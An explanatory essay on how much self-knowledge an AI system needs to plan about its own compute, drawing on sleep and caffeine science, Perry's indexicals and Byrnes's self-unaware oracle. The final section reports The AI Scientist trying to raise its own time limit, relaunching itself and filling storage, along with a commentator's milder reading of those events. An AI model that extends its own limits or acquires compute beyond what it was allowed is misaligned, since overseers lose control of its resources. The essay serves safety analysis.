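# How detailed a self-model must be to support planning about one's own compute

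## What is a self-model, and why would a system plan about its own compute?

An AI system that makes plans can also plan about itself, including about the computing resources it uses. AI safety researchers care about such plans because a system that seeks more processors or running time may do so in ways nobody intended. How much the system must know about itself to make such a plan is less settled. It might need a full technical description of its own workings, or only a rough fact or two.

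Suppose a delivery company asks an AI system for the shortest routes for two hundred vans. After a minute the system has a workable set. The routes have been getting shorter the whole time, so another ten minutes would probably shorten them further, but the operator's limit will end the run at ninety seconds. The system can hand in what it has, ask the operator for more time, or look for the file that holds the limit and change the number. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) reports a real case close to the last option. The AI Scientist, a system that writes and runs its own machine-learning experiments, hit a two-hour limit and tried to raise it to four hours instead of speeding up its code.

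Here, compute means the processor time, memory and number of parallel runs available to a system for its work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the word more broadly, to cover all the hardware, software and infrastructure that developers need to build and run AI. The van case depends on an effect that the same report calls inference-time scaling, in which a system can solve harder problems when it is given more resources while producing an answer.

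A self-model is whatever a system represents about itself and can use in prediction or planning. Even one line in a table counts if the planner reads it. A fact about the system isn't part of its self-model unless the system represents it. Every language model has a definite number of layers, for example, but may not represent that number.

There are two kinds of self-model, which are easy to confuse. A functional self-model describes how a system's results depend on its inputs and resources, as in "with twice the time I solve more problems". A mechanistic self-model describes the system's parts and how they work.

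*Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) contains an unusually clear example of a functional self-model. (JEPA is a family of neural networks that predict compressed descriptions of a scene instead of its pixels.) The planner has several levels, and each upper level sets subgoals for the level below, which has a fixed number of steps to reach them. Before choosing a subgoal, the upper level uses a trained predictor. Given the current state *z*, a subgoal *g* and the level *k*, the predictor estimates the median of the states in which the level below ends up when it pursues *g* from *z*, whether it reaches the subgoal or runs out of steps. The prediction is specific to this planner at its current ability, so the correct prediction changes as the lower level improves. The predictor does not model how the lower level searches.

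We need a few terms to describe the mechanistic form. Today's general-purpose AI systems are neural networks, which are made of many simple, connected units arranged in layers. Weights are numbers, set by training, that give the strength of each connection. A circuit is a group of connected units that together do one recognisable job. A processor is the chip that does the arithmetic.

Self-models also differ in grain, which is how finely they divide up what they describe. A mechanistic self-model can be very coarse, such as "I run on chips", and a functional one can be very fine, such as a table of success rates for five hundred types of question at twelve different time limits. Asking how detailed a self-model has to be can therefore mean asking how fine its grain must be or whether the system must know its own parts, and these questions may have different answers.

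### Six kinds of self-knowledge

At minimum, a system could know that some process produces the answers. In the van case, its picture of the world would include a program that takes in addresses, works for a while and puts out routes. Without that program, routes would simply appear in the picture, with no process that extra time could affect. This knowledge is impersonal, since an engineer watching the system could state it in the same words.

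A self-model can also include self-location, which is knowing which process, machine or account in the world is oneself. If the van company runs forty copies of the program, each with its own time limit, a copy needs self-location to know which limit applies to it. For a language model, it isn't obvious what "I" should refer to. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) defines a self-conception as a model's representation of what its "I" refers to, together with its judgements about what that thing would survive. It compares five candidates: the weights, the instance, the model family, the goal and the preferences. On the weights conception, the model ends when the last copy of its weights is gone, while on the goal conception any system that pursues the same objective is the same "I". The choice could plausibly affect how a model plans its compute, because a model that identifies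 with its weights might count an hour on a second machine as its own, while one that identifies with a single instance would have no reason to. Whether a system needs a self-conception at all is open to dispute, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has described an oracle that has none.

A system may also know its returns to compute, meaning how its results vary with the compute it uses. Computer scientists study this with anytime algorithms, which give an answer whenever someone interrupts them and a better one the longer they run. The curve of answer quality against time is the algorithm's performance profile. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* gives the example of a company with several delivery fleets and five hours to improve their routes. Given the performance profile for each fleet, the company saves the most by spending three hours on one fleet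 and two on another. The same paper proves that finding the best way to divide the time is computationally hard in general, even for an agent that can predict every profile perfectly.

A language model's success rate can rise fairly slowly as it reasons for longer. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) measured an agent at different "thinking budgets", which cap the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that the model may use for reasoning. The agent succeeded on about 24.3% of tasks with 256 tokens and about 32.5% with 8,192. Each doubling of the budget added a little over one and a half percentage points on average, and over the whole range the time per inference rose from roughly 6.5 seconds to 19. An automatic mode, which needs no hand-tuned budget, reached 32.12% in 16.74 seconds. A system that knew only that more thinking helps could use far more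 compute than the gain justified.

Who or what sets the compute is a different kind of fact, because it concerns the system's surroundings. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) gives a language model standing instructions that state its total budget and how much of it each step uses, with one call to a helper model using one unit. The model receives a message with the remaining budget after each tenth is used, and an instruction to finish once nine tenths are gone. If it doesn't finish in time, the surrounding software submits the latest helper's output, whatever its quality. The model therefore has a lot of information to plan with, but it isn't told who chose the budget or whether anyone could change it. The AI Scientist had at least one piece of this kind of information, because the limit it tried to raise was in code it could edit.

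The number of weights a system has, the kind of chip it runs on and its precision are more technical facts. Precision is the number format of its arithmetic, which ranges from 32-bit floating point down to 2-bit integers. Models can run without any of this information. *Do You Feel Dizzy?* (2026) examined Qwen3, a small language model. When the stock version has to pick its precision from a list, it picks 32-bit or 16-bit floating point, whatever format it is actually running in.

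Complete self-modification is the plan that most clearly requires a system to know its own circuits and weights. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, start from John von Neumann's work on machines that build copies of themselves, which need both a working body and a description of that body. By analogy, they argue, a language model that could rewrite itself completely would have to recover and change an adequate description of its own structure, down to its weights and the mechanisms that run them. The description could be compressed and need not list every weight. The evidence they review does not show that current models have this kind of access. But running for ten more minutes is a far smaller task than rewriting oneself, so the requirement does not carry over to planning it.

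A system can have one of these kinds of self-model without first having the others. *Learning When to Quit* (2021) deals with software that plans a robot's path and must decide when to stop looking for a shorter one. Extrapolating from progress so far works badly because improvement comes in jumps, as when the search suddenly finds a way round the other side of an obstacle. The software instead uses performance profiles from earlier problems of the same type. It divides planning time and path quality into steps and decides at each step whether to stop. This planner has a fairly good model of its returns to compute but doesn't represent which process it is. It doesn't need to, because its stop command already reaches the right process.

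Conversely, a language model may have read a published specification of itself, including its parameter count, without identifying itself as the model described or having any notion of whether a second attempt at an answer would do better than the first.

*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) orders the field differently, sorting situational awareness, roughly a system's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, into five progressive levels. From lowest to highest, they are recognising that one is an AI, telling an evaluation from real use, understanding one's own training, reasoning about what one's outputs will do to one's future, and self-modelling. The robot planner does not fit this order, because it predicts its own performance, which is part of the top level, but lacks the bottom level. The scheme may still be sound as a ranking of how much each capability should worry people,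 but it is a poor guide to which kinds of self-knowledge depend on which.

### Where the question comes from

The question grew out of a debate about oracles, which are AI systems built only to answer questions. People occasionally propose oracles as the safe way to have a very capable AI. They argue that a system that only answers questions needs no goals, and that without goals it won't try to affect the world.

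Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, replied that an oracle "needs goals in order to decide how to think". It has to plan how to acquire knowledge, extract what matters from its data and pick one answer from all the possible ones. A random arrangement of the computer's memory would do none of this, so something must be steering the system towards a very small target. Yudkowsky argues that people overlook the steering because they don't notice it in themselves. If someone asks you the time and you say "7:30", it doesn't feel as if you wanted anything. Yet you looked at a watch you had bought, by turning your head, a skill you learned as an infant. Yudkowsky derives three subgoals from the goal of answering questions: choosing efficient ways to solve problems, getting the necessary information, and improving the code, without which the system could not become powerful.

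Computing power, which is not on that list, appears in *Oracle AI*, a later reference entry on the forum LessWrong that restates the argument in terms of belief. Only a few of the many things an oracle could believe are correct, so whatever selects the correct ones is an optimisation process with correct belief as its goal. More computing power and resources could help achieve that goal. In the entry's extreme case, an oracle turns all the matter outside its box into computing hardware, killing everyone, in order to answer a question more accurately.

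The step from "has a goal" to "has a use for more compute" is fairly strong in a narrow form. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states this form by comparing the plans open to a system now with the plans open to it with more resources. If the second set contains every plan in the first, at the same value and with no added drawback, then its best plan is at least as good. The gain may be zero, though, and the result doesn't show whether a trained system would use its new options well. In practice, acquiring resources also takes time and may provoke a response. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists compute among the all-purpose resources that make an agent more effective, but calls the support for this "a bit more tenuous" because the claim that generic resources help with *any* end is an idealisation.

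All of this concerns what would be useful to the system, but the oracle argument doesn't establish what the system must know about itself. Yudkowsky's three subgoals differ in the self-knowledge they require. Choosing efficient methods requires a record of which methods have worked, which is functional self-knowledge. Improving the code requires access to it and, presumably, some idea of what its parts do. Getting information may require no self-knowledge.

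Steering doesn't by itself imply a self-model either. Yudkowsky counts natural selection as a powerful optimisation process, yet it has no representation of anything, including itself. The person with the watch is a milder case, since they don't observe the machinery that produces "7:30". Training could likewise have given an oracle its habits of thought, and the oracle would then think efficiently without ever planning how to think.

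To plan deliberately for more compute, a system must believe that a running process produces its answers, that the process does better with more compute, and that some available action would supply more. None of these beliefs is about weights or chips. People act on beliefs of the same form when they go to bed early before an exam or put off a hard problem until after coffee, though few of them could explain how a neuron works.

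## How do people plan around sleep and caffeine without knowing how neurons work?

A nurse who has to be alert at three in the morning can nap in the afternoon, drink coffee at midnight and do the riskiest jobs early in the shift. To plan this, the nurse needs to know roughly how alertness depends on sleep, the time of day and caffeine. Most adults have some version of this functional self-model, which relates inputs to results. Sleep scientists have written equations for the same kind of knowledge, so we can test how well it predicts alertness without describing neurons.

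### Sleep pressure and the body clock

The best-known equations come from the two-process model, which the Zurich pharmacologist Alexander Borbély first presented in 1979. In *The two‐process model of sleep regulation*, Borbély (2022) traces the model to an experiment on rats. The researchers kept the animals awake for 24 hours, then let them sleep at the hour when rats normally become active, so that their need for sleep conflicted with their body clock. Slow brain waves, a sign of deep sleep, increased straight away and again twelve hours later. One process seemed to depend on how long the animal had been awake and another on the time of day.

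In the model, Process S is sleep pressure, which builds up while a person is awake and drains away during sleep. Process C is a daily rhythm that comes from the body clock and takes no account of how long the person has been up. On a scale from 0 to 1, with *t* in hours and *S₀* as the pressure at the start of the period, the pressure follows two curves:

- awake: *S(t)* = 1 − (1 − *S₀*) × e^(−*t*/18.2)
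- asleep: *S(t)* = *S₀* × e^(−*t*/4.2)

For someone who always sleeps for eight hours, sleep pressure settles into a cycle between about 0.09 on waking and 0.62 at bedtime. Staying up for 40 hours raises it to about 0.90. To predict performance on a particular task, *Working around the Clock* combines the two processes as β*S* − γ*C* plus a constant, where β and γ measure how strongly each process affects that task.

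The full model has eight parameters: two time constants, upper and lower limits for sleep pressure, the thresholds for falling asleep and waking up, and the size and period of the daily rhythm. None of them describes a neuron. Skeldon and Dijk (2025), in *The complexity and commonness of the two-process model of sleep regulation*, note that nobody has yet found anything in the body that corresponds to the thresholds. Borbély's colleagues chose values that reproduced human sleep patterns. The two time constants came from a study of eight healthy people, according to *Optimization of light exposure and sleep schedule for circadian rhythm entrainment*.

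A more mechanistic model describes one group of neurons that promotes waking and another that promotes sleep, each suppressing the other. The neurons switch within seconds, while sleep pressure and the body clock change over hours. Skeldon and Dijk explain that on the slower timescale, the neuronal model reduces mathematically to the two-process model. People plan their sleep in hours, so they mostly don't need the neuronal detail.

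The simple model has errors that matter for planning. Dijk (2026), in *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model*, reviews forty years of human experiments and finds that the core idea holds up. But the early versions put the body clock's strongest push towards wakefulness in the afternoon, when it comes in the evening. Someone who goes to bed early before an exam may therefore lie awake. People can discover this by trying it, without learning anything about the brain.

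### Planning a cup of coffee

Planning around caffeine also requires knowing how fast the body clears it. The review *Sleep deprivation* gives a half-life of approximately five to six hours. Suppose someone drinks a coffee with 200 mg of caffeine at 14:00 and wants to sleep at midnight. With a five-hour half-life, 100 mg remains at 19:00 and 50 mg at midnight; with a six-hour half-life, about 63 mg remains at midnight. If they drank it at 09:00 instead, a five-hour half-life would leave 25 mg at midnight. They can choose between these plans without knowing what caffeine does in the brain.

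The half-life is an approximation, because the body clears large doses more slowly, as Ramakrishnan, Laxminarayan and colleagues note in *Dose-dependent model of caffeine effects on human vigilance during total sleep deprivation* (2014). They belong to a US Army group around Jaques Reifman that has spent years developing software for this sort of planning. The group measures alertness with a ten-minute reaction test in which people press a button whenever a signal appears. Responses slower than half a second count as lapses.

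The 2014 model first predicts how many lapses a person would have without caffeine, using the two-process model. It then multiplies that number by a caffeine factor between 0 and 1:

*g(t)* = 1 / (1 + *M* × e^(−*kt*))

Here *t* is the time since the dose, *M* grows with the dose and *k* is the rate at which the effect wears off. If *M* is 1, the person has half as many lapses just after the dose, and the benefit then fades. *M* depends on how much caffeine reaches the blood, how widely it spreads through the body and what concentration produces half the maximum effect, but the researchers combine these into one fitted number.

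Ramakrishnan and colleagues fit five parameters to reaction tests taken without caffeine and three more to the effects of caffeine. An earlier model by other researchers had 21 parameters, which they argue would be hard to fit to one person from limited data. A more detailed model can therefore be worse for planning if the planner can't get the measurements needed to fit it.

*Caffeine dosing strategies to optimize alertness during sleep loss* (2018) added an algorithm that searches for the best times and doses. In simulations based on four published experiments, its schedules improved reaction-test performance by up to 64% with the same total caffeine as the original schedules, or matched their performance with up to 65% less caffeine.

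Reifman, Kumar and colleagues (2022) put the algorithm into a public website, described in *2B-Alert Web 2.0, an Open-Access Tool for Predicting Alertness*. A user enters a sleep schedule, the hours when alertness matters most, an acceptable reaction time and a daily limit on caffeine. The algorithm considers only doses of 100, 200 or 300 mg, taken on the hour and at least two hours apart, and limits the amount of caffeine in the blood. The researchers compared its schedules with US Army guidelines in four simulated situations. In the table, impairment is the average number of milliseconds by which predicted reaction time exceeds 270 ms during the important hours.

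| Situation | Caffeine, Army | Caffeine, algorithm | Impairment, Army | Impairment, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 hours without sleep | 800 mg | 800 mg | 48 ms | 21 ms |
| Five-hour nights, morning shift, five days | 2,000 mg | 1,900 mg | 8 ms | 4 ms |
| Five-hour nights, evening shift, five days | 2,000 mg | 1,700 mg | 18 ms | 1 ms |
| Night shift with daytime sleep, five days | 1,000 mg | 1,000 mg | 45 ms | 29 ms |

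In the first situation, the Army guidelines give 200 mg of caffeine every four hours from midnight. The algorithm gives the same total within seven hours, around the time when the body clock lowers alertness most. The gain on the morning shift is only 4 ms, although it looks large as a percentage. These results are also predictions from the model the algorithm uses to choose its schedules, so they show what better timing would achieve if the model were right.

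A year later, Vital-Lopez, Doty and colleagues (2023) ran a test on people, described in *2B-Alert App 2.0*, in which 21 participants stayed awake for 62 hours. A phone app estimated each person's response to sleep loss from reaction tests taken in the first 36 hours. It then recommended the least caffeine that would keep that person's average reaction time at 270 ms for six hours, starting at the 44th hour awake. Five people got no caffeine, eleven got 100–400 mg and five got 500–800 mg. Whatever the dose, participants met the target about 80% of the time.

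Unlike the simple half-life calculation, the website doesn't account for caffeine disturbing sleep when someone drinks it shortly before bed, a limitation Reifman and colleagues acknowledge. That effect may be the most important one for a person deciding whether to have coffee at 14:00.

### Where people misjudge their own alertness

People also rely on how sleepy they feel, which can badly mislead them. Hans Van Dongen, David Dinges and colleagues published the best-known experiment on this problem in 2003. They studied 48 healthy adults aged 21 to 38. Some spent eight, six or four hours in bed each night for two weeks, while others went three nights without sleep.

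Performance in the six-hour and four-hour groups worsened steadily over the fourteen days. Participants' sleepiness ratings rose at first but only slightly after that, and they did not clearly differ between the two groups. The researchers concluded that participants were largely unaware of their growing impairment.

After two weeks of six-hour nights, the six-hour group in this experiment did as badly on lapses and on a test of working memory as people who had gone one night without sleep. Only the four-hour group reached the level of two sleepless nights, and only on those two measures. *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*, from soon.works, uses these detailed results to correct the frequent claim that the experiment showed two weeks of six-hour nights to be as bad as two nights without sleep.

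Later studies support the finding that performance declines steadily, at least when nights are short enough. *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction* compared nights of 5 and 6.5 hours. During the first week, lapses increased at nearly the same rate in both groups (1.78 in the 5-hour group and 1.77 in the 6.5-hour group). In the second week, the rate rose to 4.75 in the 5-hour group but only to 1.90 in the 6.5-hour group.

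The evidence on self-ratings is more mixed. *Differential Kinetics in Alteration and Recovery of Cognitive Processes* found that after a week of short nights, people rated themselves as sleepier in the morning but not significantly sleepier in the evening. *Total sleep time, sleep efficiency, and next day subjective sleepiness* describes several experiments in which self-rated sleepiness rose clearly after the first short night and modestly after that, and one in which strong cumulative effects began with the second night. People therefore notice some of the change, but often less than the tests detect.

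On simulated space missions, people's fatigue ratings reflected the previous night's sleep but not the shortage that had built up over weeks. *Changes in performance and bio-mathematical model performance predictions* (Flynn-Evans, Kirkley and colleagues, 2020) reports on 20 people whose missions were scheduled for 45 days, with five hours for sleep on weekdays and eight at weekends. Their average reaction times got slower over the mission, but their fatigue ratings showed no such trend. They did report more fatigue after a five-hour night than after an eight-hour one.

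The original two-process model has much the same fault. If our eight-hour sleeper switches to six hours, morning sleep pressure in the model rises from 0.09 to 0.16 after the first short night, then levels off at about 0.17. Dijk reports that slow brain waves follow this pattern quite closely, while performance keeps falling. The model has the right general form but lacks a process that builds up over many days.

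### Judgements that steer study time

A wrong self-model matters for planning only if people act on it. In 2008, Janet Metcalfe and Bridgid Finn tested whether they do, using judgements of learning, which are people's estimates of how likely they are to remember something later. These estimates are usually partly right, so a student who restudies the hardest material could be responding to the estimate or to the real difficulty. To separate the two, Metcalfe and Finn needed cases where the estimates didn't match the real difficulty.

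In the first experiment, participants saw some items three times in the first round and once in the second, and other items once and then three times. By the end, they remembered both kinds equally well, but they felt less sure of the items they had seen only once in the first round and chose to restudy those more often. In another experiment, participants gave similar confidence ratings to two kinds of word pair, although they remembered one kind much worse. Their study choices again followed the ratings.

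When participants waited before judging, both the error and the bias in what they chose to study disappeared. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* reports more generally that delayed judgements predict later memory better than immediate ones. This may be because after a delay people try to recall the answer, which measures their memory much as the reaction test measures alertness.

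### What corrected the errors?

Measurement exposed most of these errors. Reaction tests showed the decline that sleepy people failed to notice, as well as a limit to caffeine's benefits. Safety and Health Magazine's *Sleep-deprived for several days?* describes an experiment in which 48 adults slept five hours a night for five nights and took either 200 mg of caffeine or a placebo twice a day. Caffeine helped for the first two days but not for the last three. Tracy Jill Doty, one of the researchers, said they were "particularly surprised", even though scientists already understood in some detail how caffeine works.

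The finding also casts doubt on two rows of the table above. The Army guidelines for five-hour nights prescribe the same two daily doses of 200 mg, and the simulations cover the same number of days. Reifman and colleagues assume that a given dose helps more when a person is more impaired. That may be true during one long stretch without sleep, but it doesn't fit well with a benefit that disappears after three short nights.

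But measurements don't help if people don't use them. In *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs*, participants studied several word lists and received feedback on what they had predicted and what they had recalled. They still showed the same illusions, including one about the effect of font size. Explaining the illusions partly reduced one bias. The caffeine app avoids this problem because its recommendations come directly from the reaction tests, regardless of how the person feels.

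The main correction to the sleep model also required no knowledge of neurons. Van Dongen's group found that lapses in attention rose almost linearly with the total time people spent awake beyond about 15.84 hours a day. Someone who is awake for 18 hours a day builds up about 2.2 extra hours daily, or some 30 hours in two weeks. A running total of these extra hours captures the slow decline that people overlook, and anyone can keep one in a diary. Users of Reifman's software similarly enter up to a week of sleep history.

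Adenosine, a chemical in the brain, promotes sleep by acting on receptors. Caffeine blocks some of these receptors, which is why a tired person can feel alert without having recovered. *Modeling the adenosine system as a modulator of cognitive performance* represents sleep pressure as the number of occupied receptors of one type, and applies this idea to repeated short nights and recovery from them. A model based on the cause of sleepiness might predict performance better on untested schedules.

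So far the practical gain looks modest. Flynn-Evans and colleagues tried four models on their simulated missions, one of them based on adenosine. They found that such models could predict the average change but were less sensitive to differences between people, and advised against using them to decide whether an individual was fit for duty. People differ widely and consistently in how much sleep loss impairs them, and Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues (2004), in *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss*, knew of no neurobiological feature that explained these differences. The caffeine app could still adjust to each person after a day and a half of tests. People can choose when to drink coffee without knowing which receptor caffeine blocks, although they would need that kind of knowledge to design a new stimulant.

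### One body for life

An adult has thousands of nights of experience with the same slowly changing body, an advantage that software may lack. This experience gives people a lot of evidence about the choices they make most often. A crude rule such as "coffee after lunch keeps me awake" can work because the conditions under which the person learned it still hold. The sleep experiments show that people still make some errors despite this experience, and language models also tend to be overconfident.

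People also can't move to another body, where many of their rules would fail. In the 2023 caffeine experiment, some people needed no caffeine to reach the target while others needed at least 500 mg, so a dose that works for one person could be useless or excessive for another. A program can move to a different machine overnight, and its old estimates of how long a task takes may then be wrong. It could measure its performance again, as the app did with each new user, without knowing why the new machine was faster or slower.

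People can't move to another brain, so they also avoid the self-location problem that the van company's forty copies face. Someone who drinks coffee never has to work out whose alertness it will improve.

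## Must the system know that it is the one being run?

People sometimes know something about themselves without realising that it is about them. The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket counter, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with every lap, but he never caught up with anyone. Eventually he realised that the torn sack was in his own cart, and he stopped to rearrange it.

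In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack, and stopping when he realised that he was that shopper. He had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". Perry argues that no other description can replace the "I". If he had come to believe that John Perry was making a mess, he would have stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which brings the "I" back. The same is true of "the only bearded philosopher in the shop". Philosophers call words such as "I", "here" and "now" indexicals, because what they refer to depends on who uses them, where and when.

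Seeing the right person isn't enough either. In a variant of the story, Perry sees his own reflection in a mirror at the end of the aisle and takes it for the other shopper. He now believes that the man he sees, who is himself, is making a mess. But this belief would only make him walk faster to catch up with the man.

"Now" works the same way. A professor knows all morning that the department meeting starts at noon, but he doesn't leave his office until he realises it is noon. A program that knows its run ends at 14:00 likewise has to know whether it is already 13:59.

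Perry called beliefs about who, where and when one is "locating beliefs". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) compares them to the "you are here" arrow on a map, which a perfectly accurate map can lack. It adds that the location need not be a place. Perry knew which aisle he was in but not which shopper was the messy one.

### Knowing all about a supercomputer

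Perry's *Frege on Demonstratives* (1977) describes a case closer to that of an AI system. Rudolf Lingens, who has amnesia, is lost in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. However much he reads, he won't know who or where he is until he is ready to say "I am Rudolf Lingens" and "this place is aisle five, floor six".

Suppose an AI system has read everything about a certain supercomputer. It knows the number of processors, the layout of the cooling pipes and the nightly timetable, which gives eight hours to a program that looks for new materials. It can work out that this program would find more materials in sixteen hours. But if it doesn't know that it is that program, it has no reason to connect the eight-hour limit with its own work.

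If David Lewis is even roughly right, a system can't learn which system it is simply by describing its hardware more precisely. His example, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which of the two he is. Philosophers dispute whether such cases call for a special category of belief.

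Self-location also changes which action makes sense. Perry imagines two hikers who both believe that one of them is about to be attacked by a bear. The one in danger curls up into a ball and the other runs for help. Similarly, all forty copies of the van company's program might know that copy 17 has five seconds left, but copy 17 should hand in its routes while the other 39 carry on.

### An oracle with no "me"

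In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Steven Byrnes (2019) proposed building an AI system that would permanently be in Lingens's position. He hoped this would make an oracle safe to use, despite arguments like Yudkowsky's that oracles need goals. He defines a self-unaware system as one whose model of the world does not specially mark the system itself, its parts or its consequences.

Such a system could still know a lot about AI. It might run on a supercomputer in Mexico and learn from the news that an AI project uses that machine. It wouldn't conclude that the project was "me", because its model would contain nothing for "me" to refer to. Byrnes argues that no amount of third-person information yields a first-person perspective, and compares this to David Hume's view that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is".

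The system would learn by predicting missing pieces of a huge body of data, such as the text and video on the internet. One of Byrnes's examples is a future descendant of GPT-2, the language model OpenAI released in 2019. People couldn't ask such a system for help, since it wouldn't represent itself as having any inputs or outputs. Instead, ordinary software would turn each request into a search through the system's model. To look for a cancer treatment, for example, the software would search for the least improbable scenario in which someone discovers a cure within ten years. It would save the scenario to disk, and doctors could then try the treatment described there.

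A second request is harder, because by then the newspapers would be full of stories about the oracle in Mexico, and the system would include that oracle in its predictions. If people asked for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, the most plausible scenario might be that the scientists in Mexico ask their oracle, so the system would have to predict its own answer. It can't do so perfectly, because it would have to simulate itself simulating itself, without end. Byrnes suggests asking instead for a cure discovered by a group with no access to any AI oracle.

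Byrnes also thinks the oracle could help improve itself. People would show it the design of a self-unaware oracle and ask how scientists might improve it. The oracle could have a model of its own mechanism, down to the last line of code, and still not know that it was the system being modeled. The supercomputer example and Byrnes's oracle both suggest that technical self-knowledge and self-location are largely independent.

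Byrnes called the post preliminary brainstorming, and later corrected two of its examples. In one, he had written that any system that takes an input, does a deterministic computation and gives an output is self-unaware, because a correct computation gives the same answer wherever it runs. He withdrew this example because it didn't fit his own definition. A deterministic program can contain a model of the world in which it identifies itself. One commenter noted that agents trained by reward, which Byrnes had used as his example of self-aware systems, can also be deterministic.

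The other correction concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that finds the simplest program that predicts the data, and which no real computer could carry out in full. Byrnes had claimed that the result would obviously not include the statement "I am a hypercomputer running Solomonoff Induction". He later conceded that this was "not so obvious", because the method selects a predictive program and that program might represent itself. This correction is the more serious one because it also applies to ordinary training, where a simple procedure with no concept of itself can produce a network that has one.

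### Would a good predictor find itself?

The main objection in the comments was that self-location improves prediction. One commenter wrote that it often helps to know that "you are a thing that affects the world". Suppose an oracle publishes a forecast that the northern motorway will be jammed, and drivers who read it take the southern one instead. An oracle that knows the forecast is its own, and that drivers follow it, can predict the jam on the southern motorway. Training for accuracy would therefore favour systems that discover their own role.

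How strongly it does so probably depends on the data. A model that learns from a fixed archive gains little because its predictions can't change the text it reads next, whereas a model that keeps learning after its release reads about a world that its own answers have altered. Byrnes's oracle would be in the second situation if it kept its internet connection between requests, as he proposes.

The same commenter agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe in the relevant respects but said "we have no idea how to do this". Byrnes planned to label some variables as knowledge about the world and others as knowledge about the system's own run, then verify that the two never mix. Another commenter replied that a running program has no real boundary between inside and outside, only a model that assumes one. Byrnes had mentioned that a timing bug could leak information about the physical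 machine into the world-model. He also said he was still trying to understand how to program the separation and whether a powerful system could work with it.

In the same exchange, Byrnes made a concession more relevant to planning, that a system could correctly believe it was "probably implemented on some physical hardware somewhere" without knowing what the hardware was. It could then try to find out, for example by looking for news stories about AI projects. Byrnes gave this belief as an example of the kind designers should prevent.

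This belief is very coarse and doesn't specify a machine, chip or place. Yet it is enough to turn third-person knowledge about supercomputers into a list of candidates. Perry could have made the same kind of progress in the supermarket by suspecting that the sugar came from some cart on his side of the counter, possibly his own. A system that can search doesn't need technical details before it starts to plan, which limits what withholding those details can achieve.

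Byrnes's comparison with Hume may therefore be right but offer little protection. A system can acquire a first-person view without deriving it from third-person facts, because someone can tell it which program it is, or it can act and watch what changes. *On Knowing Who I Am* (Perry, 2023) takes up Ludwig Wittgenstein's suggestion that people who are unsure which person in a room they are can raise an arm and look around to see whose arm goes up.

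### More compute for whom?

In a separate online discussion about oracles, one participant argued that acquiring resources "for itself" implies self-modelling. An oracle would know what oracles are in general, but the participant saw no reason for it to think "I am an oracle, and I could answer more questions with more computers". Someone replied that hard questions require learning, and that learning well requires a system to track what it does and doesn't know. They thought it would be difficult to train a system that thinks about the gaps in its knowledge but never about its compute.

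The reply is plausible for very capable systems, but it concerns functional self-knowledge. The robot planner described earlier predicts its own progress accurately and has no self-location, so at least in simple software, functional self-knowledge doesn't require self-location.

The original argument is correct but depends heavily on the words "for itself". Suppose a system's goal is to keep the vans' routes short, and it believes that the program on machine 9 produces those routes. It then has a reason to get more time for machine 9, whether or not it is that program. An engineer at the company has the same reason. A system with an impersonal goal can therefore plan for more compute without thinking about itself, even though the extra compute may be its own.

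The system does need a link between its outputs and their effects. Another of Byrnes's commenters explained this in terms of agents, which are systems that choose actions by their predicted consequences. An agent's model of the world must contain a variable for the action, so that the agent can compare what would happen under each choice. A system that picks its words for their predicted effects is an agent even if it has never stored the sentence "I am running on this specific computer", and storing that sentence would not be enough to make a system an agent.

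Some commenters went further and argued that a process can gain resources without representing anything, as evolution does. One recalled a program that won a contest by claiming so much memory that its competitors couldn't run. Byrnes replied that bacteria under selection stumble on something useful and then repeat it, while a human can foresee the benefit and act on it the first time. He thought that only systems with foresight about the real world were unusually dangerous. The memory-hungry program didn't plan, so it doesn't contradict the claim that planning requires some self-knowledge. It does mean that an operator can't infer planning just from finding all the memory in use.

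### The AI Scientist

Byrnes meant his proposal only for oracles. He expected an agent would quickly start to model itself and adjust its behaviour to that model. The best-known cases of AI systems taking extra compute involve agents, which raises the question of how much self-location each case required.

The AI Scientist's developers at Sakana AI and two universities published the first of these cases in *The AI Scientist* (2024). Besides the attempts to extend the time limit, the paper reports two incidents. In one run, the system wrote code that kept relaunching itself until someone had to step in. In another, it saved its progress so often that the files took up nearly a terabyte.

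In *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz saw an early example of an AI system gathering resources as a means to its goal: "More compute, more storage, more copies of itself." A commenter, nostalgebraist, compared the published screenshots with the released code and reached a different conclusion.

The reply depends on the difference between an experiment and its harness, the surrounding software that calls the language model, runs each experiment and records the results. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, the system had changed a time limit inside the experiment file, which it had been assigned to edit. In the released version, the limit is in the harness, where the system can't change it. The released instructions don't mention the limit or forbid changing it.

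The relaunching also had an ordinary explanation. The instructions said that a certain command would run after each change, but were so confusingly worded that the system apparently took this as a request to run the command itself. Nostalgebraist attributed the terabyte of saved files to wastefulness.

Some doubt remains, because the screenshot of the time limit seems to come from an earlier version of the code. Nostalgebraist acknowledged that this version might have included a note about the limit. In 2026, Dharna and colleagues still quoted the developers as saying that the system modified "its own execution script". But nostalgebraist's account explains more of the details. Another commenter compared the system to junior engineers, who sometimes raise a time limit to make a failing test pass because they have misunderstood what the test is for.

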